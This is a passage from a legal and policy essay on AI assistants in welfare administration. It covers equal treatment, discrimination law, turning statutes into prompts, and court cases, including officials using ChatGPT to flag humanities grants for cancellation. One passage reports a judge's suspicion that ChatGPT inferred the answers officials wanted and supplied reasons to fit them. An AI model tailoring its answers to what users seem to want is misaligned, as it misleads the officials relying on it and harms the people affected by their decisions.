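All this assumes that both officials see the same recommendation, but an assistant with stored memory may give them different ones. If it learns from the strict official's past edits, it may recommend refusal in 40% of late claims to that official and in 20% to the lenient colleague. The difference between them then stays at 20 points however much they defer to the assistant. Claimants get the drawbacks of automation without the consistency that made it attractive to judges such as Sales. If the memory exaggerates each official's habits, the difference will grow.

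Such a difference is hard to justify in law, because no benefits statute makes a caseworker's editing history relevant to a claim. But a claimant in England would still struggle to win. After *Gallaher*, inconsistency alone is not a ground for review, so the claimant would have to show that the decision was irrational or rested on an irrelevant fact. That may be hard to prove, since the file may contain only a competent draft and a signature. *Tameside* gives some help, because an official who thinks the recommendation reflects the agency's policy, when it partly reflects the official's own habits, misunderstands the most important thing about it.

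Adaptation also makes meaningful human involvement harder to measure. One of the few convenient measures is how often officials override a recommendation, and agencies can treat a very low rate as a sign of rubber-stamping. Once the assistant has learned an official's preferences, though, a 99% agreement rate could mean either that the official defers to the assistant or that it recommends what the official would have decided anyway. To find out which, the agency would have to run the same file through several officials' accounts and compare the recommendations before anyone edits them.

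Personalised assistants can also undermine reconsideration. A claimant who asks for a second look expects the new official to correct for the first official's quirks. If both officials use personalised assistants, the second recommendation may differ because the second official has a different history with their assistant, even though the facts and the law are the same. If the agency transfers the first assistant's memory to the second, the first official's quirks may affect the new recommendation too, without the second official realising it.

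An agency can reasonably let the assistant adapt some features to the official. A new recruit may want every regulation explained, a colleague with 20 years' experience may want two lines, and an official with poor eyesight may need a different layout. The agency can still generate the proposed outcome from the same instructions and case file whichever official handles the case, without using anything the assistant remembers about that official. Officials who think the common recommendation is too strict or too generous should be able to tell whoever maintains it, so that a correction reaches all claimants and not just those whose cases they handle.

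## Deciding what may differ between two people

Even if the assistant gives every official the same recommendation, the agency must still decide how it should treat two different claimants. The law requires some differences in treatment. A parent of three, for example, should hear about benefits that a childless student can't get. Other facts about claimants should not affect how they are treated. Daly, in *“Unfairness” in Administrative Law*, quotes Lord Sumption's remark in *Gallaher* that a duty to treat people equally unless there is a reason not to "begs the question what counts as a valid reason". An agency has to decide whether each kind of fact the assistant can access is a valid reason, and it should do so before anyone writes the assistant's instructions.

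### Sorting the inputs

The table sorts inputs into four classes and shows what each may change.

| Class | Examples | Outcome | Reasons | Unprompted help | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legally relevant facts | Income, hours of care, residence, age where a statute sets an age limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Needs the state must accommodate | Blindness, dyslexia, a language the agency has to serve | Only the route to it, such as extra time or another way to give evidence | Same grounds, in an accessible form | Yes, to offer the adjustment | Yes |
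| Presentation | A request for short answers, a small screen | No | No | No | Yes |
| Facts with no effect | Race, sex or religion without a legal justification; dialect, spelling, tone, persistence, unrelated past chats | No | No | No | No |

An agency can do the sorting in five steps:

1. List the facts that the assistant could receive or infer, whatever channel they arrive through. "The user's message" is too broad an entry, because one line can contain an income, a dialect and a bad temper.
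2. For each service, look for a legal provision that makes the fact relevant, and write the provision next to it.
3. If there isn't one, check whether the fact shows a need that the law requires the agency to accommodate.
4. If it doesn't, check whether it only concerns the form of the answer, such as a request for larger type.
5. Put everything else in the class with no effect.

The agency has to decide this separately for each service, because the same fact can matter in different ways. Deafness is relevant to a claim for disability benefit. The agency needs to accommodate it when the same person has a telephone interview, and it should make no difference to an answer about council tax bands.

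The last step makes "no effect" the default. This is strict because a language model can respond to anything in its input, and a fact should count only if somebody can point to a legal basis for it. The default is harder to apply when a statute leaves the list of relevant facts open. English courts distinguish considerations that a statute requires, those it forbids, and those it leaves to the decision-maker's judgement. A hardship fund for "exceptional circumstances" depends mostly on the last kind. The agency should decide which of these facts count and publish the list, so that the choice isn't left to the model in each conversation. It also needs to let people raise unforeseen circumstances with an official, because English law forbids an agency to apply its policy so rigidly that it won't consider an unusual case.

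The assistant should handle missing facts as carefully as the facts on the list. People who are used to filling in forms state their rent, savings and household without prompting, while others leave much of this out. If the assistant treats an omission as a "no", it will give less help to people who don't know which facts matter. It should ask everybody for the same relevant facts and, if someone doesn't reply, give a conditional answer ("if your mother gets Attendance Allowance, then...").

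Tone and persistence are harder to ignore than they look, because human offices have often given more to people who complain. A user who asks the same thing three times should get the same substance each time. If they say they didn't understand, the assistant can explain it another way, because that changes only the presentation. If a message suggests that the writer's life may be at risk, the agency should treat that as a need, however rude the message is.

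### Help that nobody asked for

Agencies are most likely to overlook the column on unprompted help. An answer can be correct by most measures of accuracy and still leave out a benefit that the person could claim. Suppose the benefit is worth £50 a week, and hearing about it raises an eligible person's chance of claiming from 20% to 60%. Mentioning it is then worth an average of £20 a week to an eligible person. If the assistant mentions it to only one of two eligible people, it has treated them unequally, even if both answers were true and only one of them asked about it.

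In *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe*, a report for the Council of Europe, Xenidis (2025) suggests that discriminatory chatbots are probably less harmful than discriminatory systems for surveillance and fraud detection. That must be right for a single incident, since a false accusation of fraud can wreck someone's life. I am less confident about the total harm, because people who never hear about a benefit don't complain about missing it.

 

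European human rights law supports counting this help as a benefit. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 14 of the Convention* (2025) explains that a state which chooses to do more than the Convention requires must do so without discrimination. For example, the Convention doesn't oblige states to set up appeal courts, but a state that has them can't close them to some people without a legitimate reason. By the same reasoning, an agency that chooses to volunteer advice can't offer it only to some people without such a reason. Article 14 applies only to matters within the ambit of another Convention right. The court has brought many welfare benefits within the right to property, but it is less certain that advice about a benefit would qualify. Protocol 12 is broader, covering discretionary powers and "any other act or omission by a public authority", but only 20 states have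 ratified it, and the UK has not.

German social law goes further. A benefits authority dealing with a claimant must point out an option that is obviously useful to them, even if they haven't asked. If it doesn't, the courts can require it to put the claimant in the position they would have been in with proper advice. The second jobseeker, who lost five weeks' money, would have had a much better case in Germany than in England.

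Any agency can apply the same idea by requiring its assistant to mention a benefit whenever the legally relevant facts suggest that someone may qualify for it. People will still hear about different benefits, but only because their circumstances differ.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. In British law it generally cannot be justified unless the characteristic is age or a statute authorises the difference. Good intentions are no defence. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, and only he had to pay. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council had wanted to help pensioners. An instruction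 to an assistant can discriminate in the same way if it relies on a fact that corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic.

Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule or practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. One example is *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), a European Court of Human Rights case about tests that decided which children went to special schools. All children took the same tests, but the designers had the mainstream Czech population in mind, and a disproportionate number of Roma children ended up in special schools. A language model that works best with standard written English poses a similar risk. An agency could legitimately aim to give only answers it is confident in, but it would have to explain why the assistant couldn't ask a clarifying question, as GOV.UK Chat now does.

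Removing protected characteristics from the input doesn't prevent discrimination. Xenidis describes proxy discrimination, in which apparently neutral data carry an inequality into the result. Researchers found that a prototype developed by Austria's employment agency to predict jobseekers' prospects discriminated against single mothers and people with a migration background, among others. In a conversation, names, postcodes and spelling can act as proxies.

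Dialect itself has only patchy legal protection. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Paun Jovanović v. Serbia* (2023), a judge had stopped a lawyer from using the Ijekavian variant of Serbian while allowing the Ekavian one. The lawyer won, but Law and Pluralism's *Paun Jovanović v. Serbia* (2023) notes that both variants were official. Geordie and Jamaican English have no such status in England. A speaker of Jamaican English might have a claim based on race, but a Geordie speaker probably has none. The four-class sorting protects both speakers, because no benefits statute makes dialect relevant.

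Assistants can also discriminate by using stereotypes to fill gaps in what they know about a person. A Portuguese court reduced a woman's compensation for a medical injury that prevented sexual relations, partly because she was 50 and had two children. The European Court of Human Rights found discrimination in *Carvalho Pinto de Sousa Morais* (2017) because the Portuguese judges had relied on a general assumption without checking whether it was true of her. An assistant should ask a woman of 60 whether she is looking for work, because assuming she isn't would be the same error.

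### Treating different cases differently

Formal equality means applying the same rule to everyone. Substantive equality also concerns whether people have a comparable chance in practice, which sometimes requires treating them differently. The class of needs exists because of substantive equality.

The leading European case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Thlimmenos v. Greece*, decided in 2000. Thlimmenos, a Jehovah's Witness, had gone to prison for refusing to wear military uniform. Greek law barred anyone convicted of a serious crime from becoming a chartered accountant, so the authorities refused to appoint him. He complained only that the bar did not distinguish people convicted because of their religious beliefs from other offenders.

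In Thlimmenos v. Greece, the European Court of Human Rights held that states discriminate when they fail, without an objective and reasonable justification, to treat people differently when their situations are significantly different. It asked whether that failure had a legitimate aim and, if so, whether the means were proportionate. A state may keep some offenders out of accountancy, but Thlimmenos's offence, refusing to wear a military uniform on religious grounds, didn't suggest dishonesty, and he had already served his sentence. Greece also argued that its officials had no choice under the statute. The court answered that the state was responsible for passing a law without suitable exceptions. An agency could expect a similar answer if it argued that its software had no field for an exception.

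English judges have read the principle narrowly. In *CKS* (2026), Charedi Jewish children at private schools challenged a policy that gave free meals only to infants at state schools. They argued that they were unlike other private school pupils because their community is deprived and the state sector offers almost no Charedi education. Doughty Street Chambers' *Delimiting Thlimmenos discrimination* explains that the judge rejected the claim because *Thlimmenos* requires claimants to seek an exception from a general rule that applies to them. These children were outside the scheme, so they were asking for a different one.

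The Doughty Street article objects that this makes the result depend on drafting. A policy of giving gloves to dark-haired people and a policy of excluding everyone without dark hair have the same effect, but a blond person could invoke *Thlimmenos* only against the second. This is a good objection, and it matters for assistants because their instructions can easily be worded either way. "Offer a call-back to users who ask for one" and "don't offer a call-back unless the user asks" would produce the same conversations. An agency should consider who is worse off under an instruction, however its staff worded it.

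The Equality Act gives disabled people in Britain a stronger claim to different treatment, because it requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments. Providers must anticipate disabled users' needs rather than wait for complaints. The assistant can therefore offer everyone audio, plain language and human help from the start, which also avoids guessing who is disabled. Adjustments may extend to deadlines and forms of evidence, but they don't normally change the conditions of entitlement. The Act doesn't list language as a protected characteristic, although poor provision for people who speak little English may amount to indirect race discrimination. Welsh has its own legislation.

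*Artificial intelligence in public services* (2022), guidance from the equality regulator, the EHRC, states that public bodies' equality duty applies when they buy or adapt AI as well as when they build it. A written record of what may and may not differ between two people would help an agency show that it had considered the effects on equality, but under *Bridges* it must also check what the system actually does.

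### Unequal treatment without a protected characteristic

Many facts in the "no effect" class, such as a clumsy sentence or an old chat about parking, have nothing to do with a protected group. Legal systems differ a good deal in how they deal with arbitrary differences in treatment based on such facts.

*Gallaher* is the main English authority. The UK Supreme Court's press summary, *R (on the application of Gallaher Group Ltd and others)* (2018), explains that several companies admitted breaking competition law in return for lower fines. One of them, TM Retail, asked what would happen if another company appealed successfully, and the regulator assured TM Retail that it would get the benefit. Six companies appealed and won, and the regulator repaid TM Retail's fine with a contribution to interest. Gallaher had also settled, but it had not asked for or received any assurance, and the regulator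 refused to repay its fine.

The Supreme Court unanimously found for the regulator. The assurance to TM Retail was a mistake, but the company had relied on it and would have had a strong case for a late appeal if the regulator had not honoured it. Gallaher had knowingly taken the risk of not appealing. Lord Briggs added that an authority may choose not to repeat an earlier mistake, even if this makes treatment somewhat less equal, as long as the choice is lawful and rational.

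Under *Gallaher*, if an assistant wrongly promises one claimant a payment, the next claimant can't demand the same. Claimants still have some protection through the rationality test, which Carter discusses in *Public and regulatory*, because an agency would struggle to defend bad spelling as a reason for withholding help.

German law gives claimants more, because under Article 3(1) of the Basic Law, which guarantees equality before the law, an agency with discretion is bound by its own settled practice. If it has regularly granted a payment in certain circumstances, it must grant it to the next person in the same position or give an objective reason for not doing so. It can change the practice for the future on objective grounds. An unlawful payment to one person doesn't entitle another to the same, which is close to the result in *Gallaher*. It isn't clear when an assistant's habits would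 count as the agency's practice, but an agency that knew about them and let them continue for a year would struggle to deny that they did.

In the United States, a person can bring an equal protection claim as a "class of one" without belonging to a disfavoured group. Grace Olech asked the village of Willowbrook, Illinois, to connect her home to the water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot easement across her land, although it asked other owners for only 15 feet, and she believed it was retaliating for an earlier lawsuit. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court allowed her claim to go ahead. The claimant in such a case must show that the state intentionally treated them differently from others in a similar situation and had no rational basis for doing so.

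The court limited class-of-one claims in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), a case brought by a public employee who had lost her job. It held that such claims don't apply to public employment, where managers make subjective, individual judgements and some unequal treatment is accepted as a result. The court compared these judgements to those of a traffic officer who can stop only some of the drivers speeding on a busy road. In *Olech*, by contrast, the village had departed from a clear standard.

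A fixed benefit formula looks more like *Olech*, and open-ended advice looks more like *Engquist*. In either case, having to prove intent is the bigger obstacle, because an agency that didn't know its model gave worse answers to hesitant writers can hardly have intended it to. If the agency wrote down in advance which facts suggest eligibility for which benefits, it would at least have a standard to compare the answers with.

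### The American retreat from disparate impact

Disparate impact is the American name for indirect discrimination. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program explains that a complainant generally needs extensive statistics to show that a particular policy caused a significant adverse effect on a protected group. If the policy has a legitimate goal, the complainant must also show that a less discriminatory alternative would achieve that goal.

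For benefits, the important statute is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. In their regulations, federal agencies had long interpreted the ban as covering discriminatory effects. The National Law Review notes that private individuals have been unable to sue under those regulations since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so claimants depended on the federal government to enforce them.

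The US government has now largely stopped using disparate-impact liability. An executive order of 23 April 2025, quoted in the Federal Register (2025), made it policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible. On 10 December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its own Title VI rules on discriminatory effects. The repeal also removed a duty on programmes with a history of discrimination to take affirmative action against its lasting effects (Dorsey & Whitney, 2025).

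The departments that matter most for welfare have also repealed their disparate-impact rules, including the Department of Agriculture, which funds food assistance. The repeal at the Labor Department, which oversees unemployment insurance, took effect on 2 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *Title VI Shift* (2026). The health department announced its repeal on 23 July (HHS, 2026), and LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports that it took effect on publication the next day, without public consultation. If Michigan's case reader sent a disproportionate number of Black households for review, these Title VI rules would no longer let federal officials act unless they could show intent.

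Unequal results can still be evidence of intentional discrimination, but they are seldom enough by themselves, because the Supreme Court held in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) that the state must have acted because of the harm to the group, not merely in spite of it. Disability law still requires reasonable modifications to public services. Some states have their own rules. Illinois, for example, lets people sue over state programmes with discriminatory effects, although the 2025 order required the Attorney General to look for ways to override such laws. An American agency that keeps dialect from affecting its answers may therefore be doing more than federal law requires.

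### The case for personalised law

All these tests start from a common rule and are used to decide when to depart from it. Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat challenge that starting point in *Personalized Law* (2021), arguing that a uniform rule fits hardly anybody well. A single speed limit is too strict for a careful driver with quick reactions and too lenient for a bad driver, and they say lawmakers accepted this because they could not easily tell drivers apart. They argue that, with enough data, the state could keep the purpose of each rule and work out which command best serves it for each person. Drivers could have their own speed limits, and patients could get the drug warnings that matter to them instead of a standard leaflet that often goes unread.

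One objection to personalised rules is that people couldn't predict what the law required of them. Ben-Shahar and Porat reply that people need to know only the command that applies to them, which a phone or dashboard could deliver in time. That reply works well for a speed limit but is much less convincing for benefits, because a carer deciding whether to take on extra shifts needs to know next year's rule as well as today's, and charities can't write a guide to a rule that differs for every reader.

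Another objection is that citizens should stand equal before a common rule. The reply is that common rules already burden people unequally: a £100 fine can ruin one person's month while another person doesn't notice it. On this view, the state treats people equally if it applies the same criteria to everyone, even when the resulting commands differ. This is a strong answer to a purely formal idea of equality, and *Thlimmenos* rests on similar reasoning. But it assumes that somebody has chosen the criteria and can state them, whereas nobody has decided that a spelling mistake should get someone a worse answer from an assistant.

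Critics also worry about how much the state would need to know, and about people changing their behaviour to get a better rule. Ben-Shahar and Porat think lawmakers can exclude sensitive data, with some loss of accuracy, and can rely on characteristics that are hard to manipulate. But the remaining data can still act as a proxy for what was excluded, and benefit claimants cannot easily refuse a request for information. The risk of manipulation is another reason to ignore a claimant's wording, which is about the easiest thing to change once they learn what works.

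Their argument therefore supports personalising answers by legally relevant facts, and is particularly strong for tailored warnings and advice. It does not support the accidental personalisation that comes with a language model.

### Two carers

Suppose Ruth and Dean both live in England, earn £150 a week after tax, and spend 40 hours a week looking after their mothers. Both mothers receive Attendance Allowance, a benefit for older people who need care. People can claim Carer's Allowance if they spend at least 35 hours a week caring for someone who gets a qualifying disability benefit, earn no more than a weekly limit, and aren't in full-time education. Ruth and Dean also rent their homes and have little savings, so both may qualify for Universal Credit, which includes an extra amount for carers.

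Ruth sets out her hours, earnings, rent and savings and her mother's benefit in a tidy paragraph, asks about Carer's Allowance and requests a brief answer. Dean gives his hours and pay in broad Yorkshire dialect, asks if he can get "owt" and mentions that he is dyslexic. This is his third attempt, and he swore in the second. Last month he asked the assistant about a parking fine.

| Feature | Class | What the assistant may do with it |
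|---|---|---|
| Earnings and hours of care | Legally relevant | Use them for the outcome, the reasons and the choice of other benefits to mention |
| Mother's benefit, rent and savings, which only Ruth stated | Legally relevant | Ask Dean for them |
| Whether they are studying, which neither stated | Legally relevant | Ask both |
| Dean's dyslexia | Need to accommodate | Offer audio, simpler layout and help with the form |
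| Ruth's request for brevity | Presentation | Shorten sentences, but keep every benefit and warning |
| Dialect, swearing, third attempt, parking fine, sex | No effect | Nothing |

Once Dean has answered the questions, an auditor should be able to find the same points in both replies. Each should name Carer's Allowance and Universal Credit, give the same conditions, explain how to claim, and warn that a claim for Carer's Allowance can reduce the mother's own benefits if she gets an addition for severe disability. A model can easily drop this warning when it shortens an answer for Ruth or simplifies one for Dean, which changes the help they get as well as how it is presented.

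If the assistant mentioned Universal Credit only to Ruth, Dean's dyslexia would affect his legal position. The Equality Act covers unfavourable treatment because of something arising from a disability, so if his spelling caused the omission, the agency would have to justify it. A third carer who spelled just as badly for no medical reason could only argue, under *Gallaher*, that the difference was irrational. The assistant should treat all three alike, and the agency can ensure this without finding out why anyone spells badly.

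Carers can also suffer discrimination because of the person they look after. In *Guberina v. Croatia* (2016), the authorities ignored a child's disability when deciding whether his father qualified for tax relief on an adapted home. The Strasbourg court held that this was disability discrimination against the father.

### Claimants who bring their own agents

A fourth carer might pay for a private AI agent that finds every benefit, writes faultless claims and keeps following them up. *Agents for the few, queues for the many*, which Luke Jordan co-wrote, compares such agents to the *despachantes* whom middle-class Brazilians hire to deal with bureaucracy for them. The article predicts that if governments ignore or ban these agents, companies will run them in a legal grey zone, with the agents posing as the applicant. High development costs and legal risk would keep prices up, so better-off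 people would gain most.

The sorting removes part of this advantage. If polish and persistence don't affect the state's answers, the private agent can't use them to get a better answer. It still saves its owner time. It also spots benefits that other people miss, unless the public assistant gives everyone the same information without being asked.

Jordan's article proposes a government agency to promote fair access to AI agents, and a digital power of attorney that would let approved agents sign for a user in named services. Companies would compete to provide the agents, and the state would pay them a fixed fee for each successful application. The fee would make poorer users worth serving, but it would also reward companies for choosing easy cases. The state would probably have to pay more for difficult ones. Jordan also wants a free public agent from the start, because established companies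 may otherwise block one later. Jordan's example is Direct File, the free tax-filing service that the US tax authority launched in 2024 after years of resistance from tax-preparation firms. The government withdrew it before the 2026 filing season.

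## Writing the assistant's instructions from the law

Once an agency has decided which facts may change an answer, it has to put that decision into instructions. These are usually several steps removed from the statute. The legislature passes an act, a department adds detail through regulations, an office condenses the regulations into a staff manual, and a project team turns part of the manual into a prompt. The language model then interprets the prompt again in each conversation. Any of these steps can add a condition that isn't in the law or omit one that is, and claimants usually see only the final answer.

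### Five versions of "good cause"

Many adults who receive food assistance under the American SNAP programme have to meet work requirements, such as attending training. If they fail to meet them without "good cause", they can lose their benefit for a month or more. The table traces that phrase from federal law to an assistant's answer. The first two rows describe the law, and the other three are invented.

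| Layer | Treatment of "good cause" | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Excuses people who have good cause and leaves the Agriculture Secretary to define it | None yet |
| Federal regulation | Circumstances beyond the person's control, "such as, but not limited to" illness, a household emergency, or lack of transport or childcare | Adds a general test and examples |
| State manual | Tells caseworkers to ask for a doctor's note in cases of illness | Adds a demand for proof |
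| Prompt | "Good cause means illness, a household emergency, no transport or no childcare" | Drops the general test and closes the list |
| Model's answer | "Unfortunately, your reason doesn't count as good cause" | Turns guidance into a verdict |

Suppose a woman misses a compulsory training session because her violent former partner works in the building. She has a good argument under the regulation, since this is beyond her control, but none under the prompt, so the assistant may discourage her from raising the matter before any official hears of it. The prompt writer left out the general test and the words that kept the list open to save space, and nobody decided to exclude people like her.

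Someone has to decide what the law's vague words mean, but Congress gave this job to the Agriculture Secretary, not to a project team in a state office. The easiest protection is a working copy of the prompt that lists, next to each instruction, its legal source, the official who approved it and the date it was last checked. If an instruction has no legal source and isn't about presentation, the team has probably made new law.

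### A limit that looks exact

Legal terms that seem precise can also be hard to translate into instructions. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem using an EU rule about lorry drivers. Article 6(1) of Regulation 561/2006 limits driving to nine hours a day, or ten hours at most twice a week. A digital tachograph, a device in the vehicle, records the time. The Regulation defines terms such as "driving time", and they appear unambiguous, but courts in Spain, France and Germany have already heard disputes about the calculations.

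One difficulty is that a week ends at midnight on Sunday, while a driver's day runs from one rest period to the next. Suppose a driver works one ten-hour day early in the first week, another from Sunday evening to Monday morning, and two more later in the second week. If the Sunday shift counts towards the first week, the driver has used two extensions in each week, which is legal. If it counts towards the second, the driver has used three extensions in that week and broken the law. Article 6(1) doesn't specify which week the shift counts towards, so the programmer has to choose.

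Even deciding whether a minute counts as driving involves a choice. Early digital tachographs counted a whole minute as driving if the vehicle moved at any point in it. After an amendment in 2009, new devices classified each minute by its longest continuous activity. If a driver spends half an hour in a queue and moves for ten seconds in each minute, the old method records 30 minutes of driving and the new one records none. The nine-hour limit stayed the same, but the change to a technical annex altered how much driving it allowed.

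Guintchev and colleagues compare laws written in ordinary language with laws written in a formal language, which has a fixed grammar and meaning like a programming language. They judge both by five legal principles: legality, legal certainty, the prohibition of arbitrariness, the duty to give reasons, and clarity. Coders can read the same ordinary-language law differently, so it may be applied unevenly. Formal language removes much of that freedom, but most citizens can't read it, and it may not show the reasons for a decision. They deliberately leave out discretionary powers and AI systems.

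A prompt combines disadvantages of written guidance for officials and conventional software. Like guidance, it is in ordinary language, with the usual ambiguity, but a machine carries it out without the common sense of an experienced official. If a coder misreads the law, the mistake at least affects everyone in the same way, and a reviewer can find it in the code. Nobody fixes a language model's reading in advance, so it may differ from one person to the next, and a reviewer cannot find it in the prompt.

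Some evidence suggests that models interpret legal text inconsistently. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), repeatedly put 500 questions drawn from real disputes to leading models of the time. The models sometimes gave different answers about which side should win, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Purushothama, Waldon and Schneider, in *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), asked models how ordinary legal wording applied to a set of facts, and found that changing the question's format could produce very different conclusions. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, and error rates will have fallen since. Hard disputes are also more difficult than most benefit questions. Still, an agency shouldn't leave a term like "good cause" to the model's interpretation until it has checked that the interpretation stays the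 same when the question is put differently.

### A food-assistance prompt from Indiana

Agencies seldom publish their prompts, so researchers' prototypes are useful examples. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (Jo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes the full prompt of SNAP-LLM, an assistant that the researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Indiana's policy manual. They tried it with ten people who had been turned down for food assistance at least once. SNAP-LLM was never a state service, and the paper recommends a formal evaluation by experts before anyone deploys such a system.

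The prompt rightly names the manual as the main source, tells the model to ask about the user's circumstances and requires it to acknowledge the limits of its information. But as a translation of the law, it leaves far too much for the model to decide.

The assistant's instructions call for "relevant and concise questions" but don't list the facts that matter. In SNAP, for instance, a household with a disabled member or someone aged 60 or over can deduct medical costs above $35 a month, which may raise its benefit. The model has to come up with questions about this on its own. Another instruction is to avoid requesting personal information beyond what is needed to understand the query, so the model may treat a question about disability as intrusive and leave it out. One family could then hear about the deduction while another with the same medical bills doesn't.

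The prompt also requires a disclaimer when an answer could have "significant implications for the user". Almost any answer about food money could have such implications, so who gets the warning depends on the model. The disclaimer sensibly recommends consulting the local office, but that is a poor substitute for telling people which part of the answer is uncertain.

The manual ranks below federal regulations, but the prompt contains no instruction for cases where the two conflict or the manual is out of date. In July 2025, a month after the paper appeared, Congress extended SNAP's strictest work rules from people up to age 54 to people up to 64. An assistant still relying on the earlier manual could have told a 60-year-old that those rules didn't apply.

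The prompt's most expensive omission is that it doesn't tell the model to volunteer useful information that users haven't asked for. SNAP applicants can start a claim with little more than a name, address and signature, and the first month's benefit runs from the day they file. If a user asks what documents to collect, the assistant may give an excellent list without mentioning this, and let them spend two weeks gathering everything before they apply. They would lose two weeks' food money, much as the jobseeker in England lost five weeks' benefit.

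Some meaning also seems to have been lost in writing the prompt. Two experts, one of them a policy manager in Indiana's benefits administration, advised the team to explain policies at a fifth-grade reading level while keeping all the necessary details. The printed prompt asks only for explanations in "a clear and understandable manner", which a model could achieve by leaving out those details.

### Errors that reached the courts

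Lawsuits over older benefits software show what happens when the translation of law into software goes wrong on a large scale. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas analysed 71 federal and state court dockets (the files of documents and orders in a case) from challenges to algorithm-based decisions about disability, unemployment or nutrition benefits. The study looked for where translating statutory requirements into computer logic had produced results that departed from the law, and traced these departures to flawed data, problematic design choices and inherent limitations of the systems.

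Michigan's MiDAS illustrates both flawed data and bad design choices. Its data contained discrepancies, which is normal, but treating them all as fraud was a design choice. An assistant can fail in similar ways if it relies on an out-of-date manual, which is flawed data, or if its prompt presents a list of examples as complete, which is a bad design choice. Inherent limitations are harder to address because better drafting won't remove them. If a legal test depends on whether an official believes someone's account, no instruction can make a chatbot suitable for applying it.

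Gules-Guctas concludes that these errors are a systemic problem of governance, and that legal, organisational and technical oversight need to work together. The "good cause" example fits this conclusion, since each person could have done a reasonable job and the answer could still have been unlawful. But court cases can't show how often benefits algorithms fail. People sue when they know they have lost something and can find a lawyer, so the sample will include many cases about stopped payments and very few about advice that people never received.

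### The chatbot and the humanities grants

The most instructive case about a prompt, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, comes from outside the welfare system. In early April 2025, the US government ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, museums and other bodies. Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office President Trump had created to cut spending, ran the process. On 7 May 2026, federal judge Colleen McMahon held the terminations unlawful.

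NEH staff had already rated the grants for their connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and similar subjects. One of the DOGE officials, Justin Fox, then used ChatGPT to look for further connections in grants the staff had marked as not applicable. For each grant, he pasted in a short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin its reply with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI, and he admitted he didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague looked at the original applications.

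ChatGPT linked DEI to the digitisation of old Boston Pops concerts, an edition of Roman laws and a whaling museum that had promised visitors an "inclusive" experience. It also linked DEI to a discussion series on Chinese American veterans, but not to a programme in which veterans and other West Texans would discuss books about war. Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into the lists of grants to cancel. The government couldn't point to any case in which he had disagreed with ChatGPT and spared the grant.

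McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what answers the officials wanted and produced reasons to support them. That is possible, but the wording of the question alone explains much of the result. "Relate at all" is a very low threshold, and a museum that advertises an inclusive exhibition does relate, loosely, to DEI. A more accurate model might have given many of the same answers.

The prompt also left out most of the law behind it. The President's order directed agencies to end DEI grants only "to the maximum extent allowed by law", and the NEH's governing statute directs its chair to give "particular regard" to scholars and institutions that have traditionally been underrepresented. The prompt given to ChatGPT kept only the term "DEI", so a feature that Congress had treated as a reason to fund a grant became a reason to cancel it.

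The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so the classifications were the government's own for constitutional purposes. She repeated the point when she dealt with race, noting that Fox had done nothing to make sure that ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI wouldn't be discriminatory.

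The judgment rests on three grounds. The terminations violated the First Amendment because they penalised grantees for viewpoints and a perceived association with the Biden administration. They violated the Fifth Amendment's equal protection guarantee because the government had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose grants. And DOGE had no statutory authority to end the grants. The plaintiffs had also argued that the terminations were arbitrary and capricious under the Administrative Procedure Act, but McMahon did not give judgment on that ground. She also did not hold that agencies are barred from using chatbots.

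The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* describes the equal protection question as before the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. Meanwhile, a permanent injunction bars the government from enforcing the terminations, and First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reported in June that the NEH had begun restoring grants. In a related case about grants to University of California researchers, a different appeals court found that similar cuts probably violated the First Amendment. The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026) reports that on 16 November the Supreme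 Court declined to hear the government's appeal, which leaves that ruling in place but doesn't make it binding nationwide.

The equal protection ruling is the most useful one for claimants against benefits agencies. Claimants normally have to prove that the state meant to discriminate, which is difficult when a model produces the difference in treatment. Here ChatGPT's explanations named the characteristic, officials adopted them in writing, and Fox defended several of them under questioning. An assistant that gives a worse answer to someone who writes in dialect leaves no such explanation, so a claimant would find it much harder to show what the classification was. McMahon's reasoning about responsibility should still apply, because an agency that publishes an assistant has chosen the tool and written the prompt.

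### When an instruction needs public consultation

If the state is responsible for its prompts, it also has to ask whether it made them properly. Under the American Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency creating a binding rule must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them, a process called notice and comment. Interpretations of existing law, general statements of policy and internal procedures are exempt.

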